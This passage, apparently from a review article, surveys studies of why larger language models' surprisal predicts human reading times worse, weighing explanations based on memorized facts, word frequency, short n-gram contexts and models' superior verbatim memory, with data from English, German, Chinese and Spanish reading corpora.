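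Names were among the top two groups for every model family on both reading datasets. Predicted reading times were too short for names, other nouns and adjectives, and more so for larger models. Average surprisal on adjectives and nouns other than names was typically more than 2 bits lower for the largest model in a family than for the smallest, a bigger drop than for the text as a whole.

For some function words, larger GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models instead led to predicted times that were too long. This happened with modals (words such as "might" and "could") in Natural Stories and with words before a clause, mostly conjunctions, in Dundee. The modals' average surprisal differed by less than 1 bit between the smallest and largest models. The errors came from the regression, which has to assign more milliseconds to each bit when a model's surprisal is lower overall. Words whose surprisal has not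 fallen then get too long a predicted time.

Suppose, for example, that readers slow down by 3 milliseconds for each bit of a small model's surprisal, and that a larger model differs only in assigning the name lower surprisal.

| Word | Actual slowdown (ms) | Small model's surprisal (bits) | Larger model's surprisal (bits) | Slowdown predicted from larger model (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
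| might | 15 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Carrington | 36 | 12 | 6 | 29 |

The small model's surprisal fits the slowdowns perfectly. For the larger model, the best-fitting straight line rises by 5.6 milliseconds per bit. This line underestimates the slowdown for "Carrington" by 7 milliseconds and overestimates it for "might" by 9, even though the larger model's surprisal for "might" is just as good as the small model's. One kind of word can therefore worsen the fit on others.

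The errors on names are consistent with larger models knowing more than readers, but they could have other causes. Oh and Schuler note that names take longer to read than common nouns partly because a name like "Elvis Presley" calls up more associations than "a singer". If this takes time even when the reader expects the name, a small model could fit reading times better than a large one because its high surprisal makes up for a delay unrelated to prediction. Names are also often rare words, and their rarity could explain much of the pattern.

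Oh and Schuler did this analysis to explain the decline in fit after they had found it. The analysis shows where the decline arises, but they did not measure whether the models had memorized the relevant facts or whether the readers knew them.

### Exact passages, facts and phrases

"Memorization" can refer to several kinds of knowledge, and the evidence differs for each. A model may be able to continue a particular document word for word. Oh and Linzen use the example of the Declaration of Independence, which models probably predict accurately but most people could not recite. A model may also have learned a fact, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace, from many differently worded sentences. It may also have learned more fixed expressions, from many dialects and styles, than any one reader knows. Anyone who knows the idiom can easily predict "beans" after "spill the" in a suitable context,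 without needing any fact about the world.

The errors on names could come from any of these. "Presley" is easy to predict after "Elvis" because the two words often occur together, but predicting "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" requires knowing where he was born. Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models are particularly good at predicting the later parts of names from the earlier ones. That ability is closer to knowing a phrase than to knowing a person's history.

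### Did the models train on the test passages?

Most texts used in reading experiments are online, so models may have trained on them. If larger models memorized those passages better, the whole decline in fit could be due to the choice of texts. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, checked this in two ways.

They first searched for text from five English reading corpora in Pythia's training data, which has roughly 300 billion tokens, and in a reconstruction of GPT-2's. For each passage, they found the longest sequence of tokens that also occurred in the training data. Provo was the only corpus with whole passages in both training sets, and most of these passages occurred fewer than ten times in each. For the other corpora, the longest matches were short compared with the passages.

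They then divided Pythia's training data into 143 portions and kept only those that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage in the five corpora. This left enough text to train three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens each. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five corpora.

Finally, Oh and colleagues trained the three models further on the reading passages. After five and ten updates, both perplexity and fit to reading times had fallen, more so for the larger models. Training on the test passages would therefore exaggerate the decline in fit, but the decline also occurs without it.

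This is good evidence against verbatim recall of the test passages being the main cause. Oh and colleagues conclude that larger models predict names and rare words better because they learn more complex associations between words, rather than exact sequences. But remembered facts and phrases could still be causes, because a sentence like "Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo" is short enough to pass an 11-token limit, and the filter does not remove paraphrases. The new models were small, so the experiment does not show how much verbatim recall adds to the decline in models with billions of parameters.

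### Matching a model to expert readers

If readers' knowledge matters, a model with the same knowledge as a group of readers should fit that group's reading times better. In *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) tested this with eye-tracking data from 75 native German speakers, 43 of whom studied biology and 32 physics. All 75 read six biology and six physics texts from textbooks, each about 158 words long.

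Students read faster in their own field. In the regressions, this advantage was about 11 milliseconds per word in first-pass time, 23 in go-past time and 81 in total time. Technical terms also slowed them less there. They answered more background-knowledge questions correctly in their own field, which supports using field of study as a rough measure of what they knew.

Škrjanec and Demberg took a German version of the smallest GPT-2 and trained one copy further on biology and another on physics. The extra text, about 10.6 million words for biology and 6.5 million for physics, came from Wikipedia and a popular science magazine. In one analysis, they took surprisal from the model that matched the text's subject, so the biology model supplied the values for biology texts regardless of who was reading. In the other, they used the model that matched the reader's subject, so the biology model supplied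 the values for biology students even when they read physics.

The table shows the gain in log-likelihood from adding each kind of surprisal to a baseline that included word length, word frequency and the reader's expertise.

| Source of surprisal | First-pass time | Go-past time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 77.2 | 110.6 | 141.3 |
| Model matched to text | 83.6 | 114.5 | 145.4 |
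| Model matched to reader | 85.8 | 154.6 | 175.8 |

Matching the model to the reader made the gain 40% larger than the general model's for go-past time and 24% larger for total time. Both differences were significant. Matching the reader was also significantly better than matching the text on these two measures, but it was no better for first-pass time. Knowledge of the field may matter more when readers go back to work out a difficult passage than when they first look at a word.

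Škrjanec and Demberg used the same data to choose the stage of training that fit the readers best and to compare the models, which could favour the models matched to readers. This choice is unlikely to explain the result for the late measures, because the models matched to texts fit the readers about equally well throughout training. A better predictor of the text was therefore a worse model of people outside the field, as the memorization explanation implies.

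The amount of specialist training also mattered. Škrjanec and Demberg saved checkpoints after 4 to 16,384 training steps, with eight text samples per step. When they updated all of the models' weights, the fit to first-pass times was best after about 256 steps, and the fit to the late measures was best after about 1,024. Both fits then declined, although the models kept getting better at predicting specialist text. The physics model needed less training than the biology model to reach its best fit.

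Oh and Linzen interpret this decline as a sign that the models acquired superhuman expertise. The decline could also have occurred because the models got worse at predicting ordinary language. Škrjanec and Demberg found that the physics model's perplexity on general text began to rise at about the stage where its fit to reading times was best. A model that is getting worse at predicting common words could fit reading times less well even if it knows no more physics than the students.

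A second training method might have separated the two explanations, but the models learned too slowly with it. This method kept the original weights fixed and trained only small added layers, called adapters. For the late measures, fit was best after about 4,096 steps, and for biology it might still have been improving at the end. But after all 16,384 steps, the adapter models had only reached about the perplexity that the fully updated models had after 1,024, so their fit might also have declined with more training.

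The study shows that matching a model to readers' experience can improve the fit, but it shows this for two groups of students, not for particular facts. It used the same surprisal values for every biology student, regardless of what each knew about a text's topic.

### Measuring what readers know

The evidence so far that models' superior knowledge reduces their fit to reading times is correlational, and Oh and Linzen describe it as preliminary for this reason. Larger models have lower surprisal on names, and readers slow down on names, but in most datasets nobody knows which readers knew which names. Several studies changed the models' training data, but none changed or measured readers' knowledge of the individual facts that make a word predictable.

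Oh and Linzen propose collecting reading times on sentences about real people and places, and using a questionnaire to ask whether each reader knows the relevant fact. If readers' missing knowledge explains a strong model's errors, readers who know where Elvis was born should read "Tupelo" faster than those who do not, and the model's surprisal should underpredict reading times mainly for those who do not. If the errors were just as large for readers who knew the fact, missing knowledge could not be the reason. The same design would work for idioms and famous documents.

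A questionnaire given just before the reading could remind people of the answer, and one given just afterwards would be too late to test what they already knew, because they would have read the answer in the sentence. Giving the questionnaire some days before the reading, with the relevant questions hidden among many others, would reduce both problems.

Oh and Linzen suggest using model editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model, to remove facts that most readers do not know. If the model's predictions then fit reading times better on the affected words, this would be much stronger evidence than a comparison between large and small models, which differ in many other ways. The test would work only if the editing left the model's other predictions largely unchanged, and researchers do not yet know how best to do that.

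## Is the gap explained by word frequency and short word sequences?

Larger and longer-trained models improve most on rare words, which people still read slowly. This pattern includes the errors on names, since most names are rare, as well as ordinary words such as "coriander". A related explanation is that reading times depend mainly on how often a word follows the one or two words before it, so a model predicts reading times less well once it makes good use of more context. Both explanations have good support in English. In Chinese, the short-sequence explanation works for two collections of reading data but fails for a third.

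### Rare words and larger models

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) compared the seventeen GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models described earlier and eight Pythia models. They used reading times from four English datasets, including Natural Stories and Dundee. The other two were GECO, for which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel, and Provo, for which 84 people read 55 short passages. Their baseline included word frequency, which they counted in about 33 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They fitted a regression for each model, sorted the words of each dataset into five groups by frequency, and calculated the average squared error in each group.

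Smaller models generally gave smaller errors in predicted reading time on all four datasets. This advantage was significantly greater for the rarest fifth of words than for the other groups (p < 0.05). Larger models assigned these words much lower surprisal than smaller models did, so the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. For common words, surprisal differed little between models, and the errors that grew with model size were mostly overestimates, as with "might" in the earlier example.

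The gains from better prediction are likely to be somewhat concentrated on rare words, because a better predictor has far more room to improve on each one. Without context, a word that makes up 5% of a text has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, while a word that occurs once in a million words has about 20. Context can lower the common word's surprisal by at most 4.3 bits on average, but it can lower the rare word's by up to 20. The finding that people do not read rare words correspondingly faster is more informative than this concentration.

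The order in which models learn words can also explain the peak at about two billion training tokens. Oh, Yue and Schuler computed surprisal at nine points in Pythia's training. For the first 256 steps, models of every size mainly learned to predict frequent tokens, then rarer ones. Up to step 1,000, model size made little difference, and learning rare words reduced the errors in predicting how long people took to read them. After that, the surprisal of rare words kept falling, especially in larger models, and the errors grew again. The same process therefore accounts for the effects of both training and model size.

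Larger models use both distant and nearby words to predict rare words. When Oh, Yue and Schuler cut the context to 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisal on the rarest words rose more for larger models than for smaller ones. But even with nine tokens, larger models predicted these words better.

If stronger models' surprisal reflects word frequency less, adding frequency to a regression that predicts reading times from surprisal should improve the fit more for those models. *Word Frequency Modulates the Effects of Model Size and Training Data Amount* (Oh and Schuler, 2025) tested this on ten reading-time measures from five English datasets, using four Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at five points from step 1,000 to the end of training. Frequency improved the fit on held-out data more when the surprisal came from larger models trained on more text, and model size and training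 amount interacted (p < 0.001).

However, adding frequency to the regression did not fully correct the fit, and model size and training amount still affected the errors most for the rarest words. A frequency term adds the same number of milliseconds to a rare word wherever it occurs, so it cannot adjust for the particular sentences in which the model predicted the word but the reader did not expect it.

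### How much of surprisal is frequency?

Surprisal combines how rare a word is in general with how much the context helps to predict it. The number of bits that the context removes is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and its context:

PMI = −log₂ P(word) − surprisal(word in context)

*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the sentence opening "The soup was seasoned with". The surprisal in context comes from mGPT, a multilingual model, and the frequencies from a published word list.

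| Word | Surprisal from frequency alone (bits) | Surprisal in context (bits) | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 14.62 | 2.96 | 11.66 |
| coriander | 20.10 | 8.58 | 11.52 |

In context, "coriander" has 5.6 bits more surprisal than "salt". The context lowers the surprisal of both words by about the same amount, so nearly all of this difference comes from "coriander" being the rarer word. If readers spend longer on "coriander", the cause could be its rarity rather than how well it fits the soup context.

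Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, show that regressions cannot tell surprisal and PMI apart once they include frequency. Write F for the surprisal from frequency alone and S for the surprisal in context, so that S = F − PMI. Then

b₂ × F + b₃ × S = (b₂ + b₃) × F − b₃ × PMI

The two sides give identical predictions for every word, but frequency has a different weight in each. The share of reading time that a researcher attributes to context therefore depends partly on how they write the equation.

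Opedal and colleagues separated context from frequency by subtracting from surprisal the part that frequency could account for. This left a measure of context uncorrelated with frequency. They applied it to gaze durations in eleven languages from MECO, a multilingual eye-tracking corpus, again with surprisal from mGPT. Surprisal and frequency were correlated at 0.57. The new measure explained much less of the variation in reading times than ordinary surprisal did, and this held across the languages.

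This method assigns to frequency everything it shares with surprisal, which favours frequency. Opedal and colleagues therefore also tried assigning the shared part to surprisal. Frequency still explained more than surprisal in most languages, so the result does not depend only on how the shared part is assigned.

Their frequencies and surprisal values came from different sources, which could distort the comparison. Hopton and colleagues instead estimated both from mGPT, by having it generate text and averaging the probabilities it gave each word. The choice of source can matter a great deal for individual words. By this estimate, the soup context lowers surprisal by 22.9 bits for "coriander" and 16.7 for "salt", no longer by equal amounts. But mGPT tends to generate text in Hebrew, Greek and Russian, which is of little use for estimating the frequencies of English words, so Hopton and colleagues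 also tried a version that sampled each language separately. Frequency remained a better predictor of gaze duration than surprisal in context.

Opedal and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why larger models fit reading times worse. A medium-sized model predicts rare words from context less well than a larger one, so its surprisal stays closer to word frequency, which strongly affects reading times. Their study used only one model, so it did not test this explanation. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence by showing that surprisal becomes less correlated with word frequency as Pythia models get larger.

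The same study measured how well surprisal tracks the novelty of metaphors. The best match came from the smallest model (70 million parameters) after only 128 training steps (about 268 million tokens). Surprisal was also closest to word frequency at that point. A model can therefore match a human measure well because it has barely begun to use context, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that it predicts as people do.

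### Prediction from the last one or two words

Reading times seem to depend on very short contexts as well as word frequency. N-gram statistics cover both. A unigram model uses only a word's frequency, a bigram model adds the one preceding word, and a trigram model adds the two preceding words. In *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, Goodkind and Bicknell (2021) found that such statistics helped explain reading times even after accounting for surprisal from the full context. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times on natural text mainly reflect n-gram statistics for small n, and that neural models fit reading times best when their predictions resemble those statistics.

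Michaelov and Levy's argument begins with the timing of eye movements. On average, readers spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word. Planning an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds, and the movement itself takes up to about 40. If a reader spends 250 milliseconds on "with" and then 250 on "salt", they must start planning to leave "salt" about 430 milliseconds after first looking at "with" (Michaelov and Levy put the maximum at 450). The N400 response to "with", which lasts from about 300 to 500 milliseconds, is still under way then. Later brain responses, which researchers associate with fitting a word into the sentence, have not started.

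The time a reader spends on "salt" can therefore hardly depend on having fully interpreted everything up to and including "with". An n-gram prediction only requires the reader to have identified the preceding words, which takes less time.

But this argument mainly limits the role of "with", the last word before "salt". The reader looked at "seasoned" almost 300 milliseconds before "with" and has had longer to interpret it and everything before it. Michaelov and Levy accept that this earlier context can affect reading, but they expect its effect to be hard to detect in natural texts, because writers generally try to be coherent and do not build in difficulties as experimenters do.

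The argument also applies most directly to first-pass time, but much of the English evidence for inverse scaling uses go-past time. Michaelov and Levy reply that go-past time is mostly first-pass time. In both Provo and GECO, readers did not return to about 83% of words after the first pass.

In their first experiment, they calculated n-gram surprisal from six text collections, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, and compared it with average reading times for 2,449 words in Provo. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally had the highest correlations with reading times. The correlation fell with each additional word of context, up to 5-grams. Larger collections tended to give lower correlations for sequences of three or more words and, if anything, slightly higher ones for unigrams and bigrams.

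This result is consistent with readers relying on very short sequences, but memorization by the model could also produce it. "Presley was born in Tupelo" is five words long, so a 5-gram model trained on enough text could predict "Tupelo" from the previous four words alone. A table of 5-grams built from trillions of tokens contains many facts and set phrases that a given reader does not know.

The source of the text mattered too. Counts from C4, a cleaned collection of general web pages, matched reading times better than its size would suggest. Michaelov and Levy think C4 may be more natural than collections heavily filtered for quality. Similarly, Hopton and colleagues cite a finding that word counts from film and television subtitles seem to reflect people's experience better than counts from edited publications. Some of the mismatch between models and readers may therefore come from the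 kind of text models learn from.

### What a correlation of 0.993 shows

In their second experiment, Michaelov and Levy tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they calculated how strongly the model's surprisal correlated with n-gram surprisal and with reading times across the words in Provo. They then measured how closely the two correlations rose and fell together across checkpoints. The third experiment added GECO and two more model families. Open GPT-2 is a reproduction of the two smaller GPT-2 models, and Gemstone is a set of 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters.

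The table gives the results for first-pass time.

| Dataset | Models | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provo | Pythia | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| Provo | Open GPT-2 | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 |
| Provo | Gemstone | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| GECO | Pythia | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| GECO | Open GPT-2 | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| GECO | Gemstone | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

In every row, a model's similarity to bigrams best tracked how well it matched first-pass times. Similarity to word frequency alone tracked this match much less closely for Pythia and Open GPT-2, which suggests that the preceding word also matters. The results for other measures fit the timing argument less well. For Pythia, similarity to trigrams tracked the match to first-fixation times better than similarity to bigrams did, even though first fixation is the earliest measure and should leave readers the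 least time to use context.

The 0.993 for Pythia on Provo shows that the checkpoints that correlate more strongly with bigram surprisal also correlate more strongly with reading times. It does not mean that bigrams explain 99% of the variation in reading times. Suppose three checkpoints have correlations of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.70 with bigram surprisal, and of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30 with reading times. These two sets of numbers are perfectly correlated, but even the best checkpoint accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reading times, since 0.35² is about 0.12.

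Such a correlation shows that two things change together during training, but not that one causes the other. Anything else that peaks at the same stage would give a similar result. Checkpoints of one model are also not independent, because each continues from the one before. Part of the agreement comes from the start of training, when a model has learned almost nothing and matches neither n-grams nor readers. Its match to both then improves as it learns basic facts about English. Every explanation would predict this early rise, so the later decline is more informative.

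These are also plain correlations, without the usual controls for word length and frequency, which could account for part of the match.

A more direct test is to predict reading times from n-gram surprisal itself. The neural models did slightly better than this at their best checkpoints. Michaelov and Levy suggest that neural models may estimate the probability of unseen sequences better than their simple counting method does, or may capture other things that readers respond to, such as how closely two words are related in meaning. The best GPT-2 and Pythia models also fitted the self-paced reading data of Nusbaumer and colleagues better than either n-gram model did.

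Limiting a neural model's context gives a related test. Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, used mGPT to predict how long 45 Chilean readers spent on words in Spanish passages. Surprisal helped predict reading time beyond word frequency and length, even when the model was given only the previous three words. The effect was weaker than with the whole preceding passage, so the earlier words seem to have mattered too. The study measured total fixation time, which includes rereading, so it does not rule out n-gram-like prediction during the first pass.

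### Three collections of Chinese reading data

In October 2026, Zhu, Xu and colleagues published *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, which tested the n-gram account in Mandarin. They trained five models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text and saved 40 checkpoints of each. The reading times came from three eye-tracking corpora: GECO-CN, in which 30 people read a detective novel; HKP, in which 98 people read news reports; and the Chinese part of MECO, in which 39 people read encyclopedia-style passages.

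The table shows the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal to a baseline with word length and frequency, averaged over checkpoints from step 300,000 of 750,000 onward. The gains depend on the number of observations, so they are comparable only within a corpus.

| Corpus | Measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | First fixation | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
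| GECO-CN | Gaze duration | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| GECO-CN | Total time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP | First fixation | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
| HKP | Gaze duration | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| HKP | Total time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO | First fixation | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| MECO | Gaze duration | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |
| MECO | Total time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

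On GECO-CN, every increase in size improved the fit, although the improvements became small. On MECO, the largest model did far worse than the smallest on all three measures. On HKP, the smallest model best fit first-fixation times, while the 160-million-parameter model best fit total times. The same models showed both normal and inverse scaling, depending on the text and the reading-time measure.

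The n-gram account works well for HKP and MECO. For every model size and measure, the fit declined after its peak, together with the similarity between the models' surprisal and trigram surprisal. In GECO-CN, however, checkpoints with surprisal more similar to trigram surprisal tended to fit worse across all of training, for every model above 14 million parameters (correlations from −0.32 to −0.92). This at least shows that the high positive correlations in English are not mathematically inevitable.

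The problem is clearest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The table compares how far the model's trigram similarity and fit fell between their peaks and the end of training.

| | GECO-CN | HKP | MECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in correlation with trigram surprisal | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Loss of fit, first fixation | 1% | 41% | 76% |
| Loss of fit, gaze duration | 1% | 27% | 84% |
| Loss of fit, total time | 3% | 24% | 85% |

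The model's predictions diverged from trigram predictions by the same amount on GECO-CN and HKP, but its fit to reading times fell by almost nothing on GECO-CN and by a quarter or more on HKP. Diverging from n-gram predictions is therefore not enough to make a model fit reading times worse.

Poor n-gram estimates might be part of the reason. The n-gram model was trained on Chinese Wikipedia, and it predicted the novel in GECO-CN less well than the other two corpora. But trigram surprisal correlated with total reading time about as well on GECO-CN (0.42) as on HKP (0.47) and MECO (0.39), so poor estimates cannot explain the whole difference.

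Zhu and colleagues also consider genre, since GECO-CN is the only corpus of fiction. Genre alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the English GECO uses the same novel and larger models fit it worse. The two versions differ in language and readers, and the studies used different models, so any of these differences could matter.

The GECO-CN results are also a difficulty for the frequency account. Oh, Yue and Schuler expected their explanation to hold in other languages if the models were large enough and had enough training text. The Chinese models trained on fifteen times as much text as Pythia had seen when its fit peaked, yet the largest fitted GECO-CN best. Dividing the Chinese words by frequency, as in the English study, would show whether large models still predict reading times that are too short for rare words in this novel.

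### Rarity or missing knowledge?

The frequency account is partly the same as the memorization account. "Tupelo" and "Carrington" are rare words, and a model that has learned the relevant facts will predict them better than many readers can. Oh, Yue and Schuler attribute the poor fit to "superhumanly complex associations" that large models learn for rare words. On this view, models outperform readers on rare words partly because they have memorized facts and phrases. The experiment by Oh, Zhu and Schuler is consistent with this, since it ruled out only exact recall of the test passages as the main cause.

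The accounts differ if rare words take longer to recognize even when the reader expects them. A strong model would then predict too short a reading time for "Tupelo", even for people who know where Elvis was born. Oh, Yue and Schuler leave open whether frequency has this separate effect or whether a more humanlike surprisal would include a frequency effect that large models have lost.

An experiment could separate the effect of word rarity from that of readers' missing knowledge by using sentences that have only one of the two. Few readers know that Libya's flag from 1977 to 2011 was plain green, but "green" is a common word. "Umbrella" is much rarer, but almost everyone can predict it after "It started to rain, so she opened her". If missing knowledge causes a strong model's errors, the model should predict too short a reading time for "green" but not for "umbrella". If rarity causes them,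 the errors should be larger for "umbrella".

Škrjanec and Demberg's results suggest that knowledge matters beyond general word frequency, since matching the model to a student's field improved the fit even when the baseline included frequency. But a biology student has seen biological terms far more often than a physics student has. How often each reader had met each word might explain part of the improvement, which would make frequency and knowledge hard to tell apart.

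Readers might also slow down at "umbrella" because they have partly forgotten the earlier words and so have to rely more on how common a word is in general. Shain (2024), in *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, points out that this could look like a separate frequency effect in a regression, because the language model used to calculate surprisal has access to the exact context.

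## Do models remember the text better than readers do?

Models remember exact wording better than readers do. A transformer can use a word from a thousand words back as easily as the previous one, while readers forget much of what they have read. When a passage repeats, a model's surprisal falls almost to zero and stops predicting how long people take to read. The effect on ordinary text is less clear, because weakening a model's memory improves the fit to reading times in some experiments and worsens it in others. The mismatch is much larger for garden-path sentences, and it remains there even when models have limited memory, so its main cause in those sentences seems to be surprisal theory itself rather than stronger prediction.

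### How a transformer keeps earlier words

Transformers retrieve earlier words through a calculation called attention. At each position, the network compares the current word with the words before it and gives each one a score for relevance. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

The network uses these weights to average its representations of the words and passes the result to the next layer. If a word 800 places back has a score of 5 and the previous word has a score of 2, the distant word gets e³, or about 20, times as much weight. A network can learn to give recent words higher scores, but the calculation itself doesn't reduce a word's weight with distance. The only limit on distance is the context window, the longest stretch of text the model can process at once. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens,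 and Oh and Linzen say the windows of current models hold tens of thousands or even millions of words.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, cite evidence that people's recall declines as a power of elapsed time. For example, if recall were proportional to t^(−0.5), where t is the delay, it would halve each time the delay quadrupled. Readers also confuse similar words in memory. They struggle to work out that the rat did the eating in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", an example from Oh and Linzen.

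Exact recall helps prediction because names and topics tend to recur within a text. In a 19th-century Russian novel, a model can easily predict the name of a character whom many readers have forgotten.

Models also learn to copy repeated sequences. Some attention heads, the units that each carry out one attention calculation, specialize in this. If "washing dogs" occurred earlier in a text and "washing" appears again, such an induction head gives most of its weight to "dogs", which makes "dogs" a likely prediction. According to Oh and Linzen, transformers develop this ability only after considerable training, so it could contribute to the decline in fit that begins partway through training.

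### Repeated passages

Vaidya and colleagues compared how well people and GPT-2 remember repeated text. They took five passages, most 50 to 65 words long, from transcripts of spoken stories and showed them to 100 people. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row, one word at a time, with 400 milliseconds per word. About every 13 words, the display stopped and participants had ten seconds to type the next word, with the previous ten words in view. After a mistake, they saw the correct word. The researchers gave the same text to the smallest GPT-2, which they had adapted to predict whole words.

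On the first showing of one 65-word passage, people and GPT-2 tended to get the same words right, and the correlation between their accuracies was 0.87. It fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly each time, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single showing. The correlation fell partly because GPT-2 got nearly every word right, which left little variation in its accuracy to correlate with people's. The difference in accuracy is better evidence that GPT-2 remembered the text better than people, who still missed words they had seen only a minute or so before.

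The researchers then weakened GPT-2's memory by adding a bonus to the attention scores of recent words, one layer at a time. The bonus shrank as a power of distance. They fitted its strength to people's answers on one passage and tested it on the other four. In layer 6, where induction heads became prominent, the bonus raised the model's correlation with people by about 0.2 on later showings and lowered it by about 0.03 on the first.

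The bonus also made GPT-2 worse at predicting new text without repetitions. Perplexity rose by more than 40% when the bonus was applied in layer 6 and by roughly 15% in layer 9, where the match to people improved most. Some of GPT-2's general predictive ability therefore seems to depend on a memory that people lack. But the bonus improved the match in every layer, even those before induction heads became common, so these heads may not be the only mechanism involved.

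A similar mismatch appears in eye movements. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used the full OneStop dataset, in which 360 people read newspaper articles. Each person read ten articles and then reread two of them. Half of the readers saw a question before each paragraph, so they were looking for an answer as they read.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated surprisal for the second reading in two ways. When the model had only the current paragraph as context, surprisal still predicted gaze durations, though less well than on the first reading. When the context also included the earlier reading, surprisal was close to zero and in nearly all cases had no predictive power. The longer context was closer to what the readers had seen, but it gave worse predictions of their gaze durations. Readers still spent longer on words that had been hard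 to predict the first time.

In the main test, the model received the two copies of a paragraph one after the other, whereas readers had at least three other paragraphs in between. Adding the intervening paragraphs to the model's context gave a similar result. Gruteke Klein and colleagues add that the mismatch may not come entirely from the models, because reading times can change for reasons unrelated to expectation. For example, people may skim a passage that matters little to their purpose, even if its words are hard to predict.

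These experiments show that models have far better verbatim memory than readers, but they do not explain why larger models fit ordinary reading worse. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested 30 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and all of them had near-zero surprisal on the repeated text, including the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which fitted reading times best overall. Most texts also do not repeat whole paragraphs. To find out whether memory matters in ordinary reading, researchers have to limit the models' memory on ordinary texts.

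### Cutting the context short

The simplest way to limit a model's memory is to delete earlier words from its input. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, did this with English and Japanese models and compared the resulting surprisal with gaze durations. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood per data point, multiplied by 1,000, for GPT-2 on the English Dundee corpus.

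| GPT-2 model | Whole sentence so far | Last 4 words | Last 2 words | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Medium | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Large | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| XL | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Limiting the context to the previous word increased the gain by 32% for GPT-2 XL and 10% for GPT-2 Small. The larger model's disadvantage shrank from 1.3 to 0.2. This is what one would expect if larger models fit worse because they make better use of earlier words.

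The Japanese results are less favourable to this explanation. Shorter contexts improved the fit of all three kinds of Japanese model, by 12% to 23%. But the larger of the two transformers remained as far behind the smaller one as before (8.1 against 10.7 with the whole sentence, and 10.0 against 12.8 with one preceding phrase). Kuribayashi and colleagues had trained these models on text cut into short pieces, so the training included passages that start in the middle of a sentence.

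A one-word context is also implausible as a model of human memory, since readers don't forget the start of a sentence by the third word. The English result could instead support the n-gram account of reading times, because cutting the context to one word turns any model into something close to a bigram model. The experiment cannot show whether readers have forgotten the earlier words or haven't had time to use them.

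However, much longer contexts can fit better than short ones. In Kuribayashi and colleagues' study, the "full" context was only the preceding words of the current sentence, an average of 13 in English. Kajikawa and colleagues tested 28 context lengths, from 1 to 1,023 tokens, on four English datasets. Below about 20 tokens, shorter contexts often fitted better, with a local peak at around 2 to 4 tokens. Beyond about 20 tokens, the fit improved again, and it was generally best at about 500 to 1,000 tokens. The pattern was weaker in Provo, whose passages average only 60 tokens.

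The two studies are therefore compatible. Kuribayashi and colleagues compared contexts within the range where shorter tends to be better, and did not test the much longer ones that turned out best. Reading times seem to depend on both the last few words and the content of the text several paragraphs earlier. Consistent with this, Portillo López found that the whole preceding passage predicted Spanish reading times better than three words did.

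One thing readers remember from earlier paragraphs is who and what the text is about. In an example from Kajikawa and colleagues, a reader who sees "The poor girl" after "Mary pushed Sue" will connect it with Sue, which changes the words they expect next. To measure how much such links matter, the researchers replaced repeated mentions of people and things in the model's input with pronouns, but used reading times from people who had read the original text. This reduced the advantage of long contexts by 20% to 40%, much more than a comparison change did.

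A reader can remember that Sue is the one who fell without remembering the sentence that said so. Results for names hint that models retain more than this. When Kajikawa and colleagues extended GPT-2 Small's context from 2 tokens to as many as 1,023, surprisal fell more for names than for any other kind of word, but its fit to human reading did not improve significantly for names, though it did for common nouns and verbs. The estimate for names varied widely between datasets, so the result does not prove that the model remembered names better than readers did, but it does show that a large gain in prediction need not bring a better match to reading.

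### Gradual forgetting

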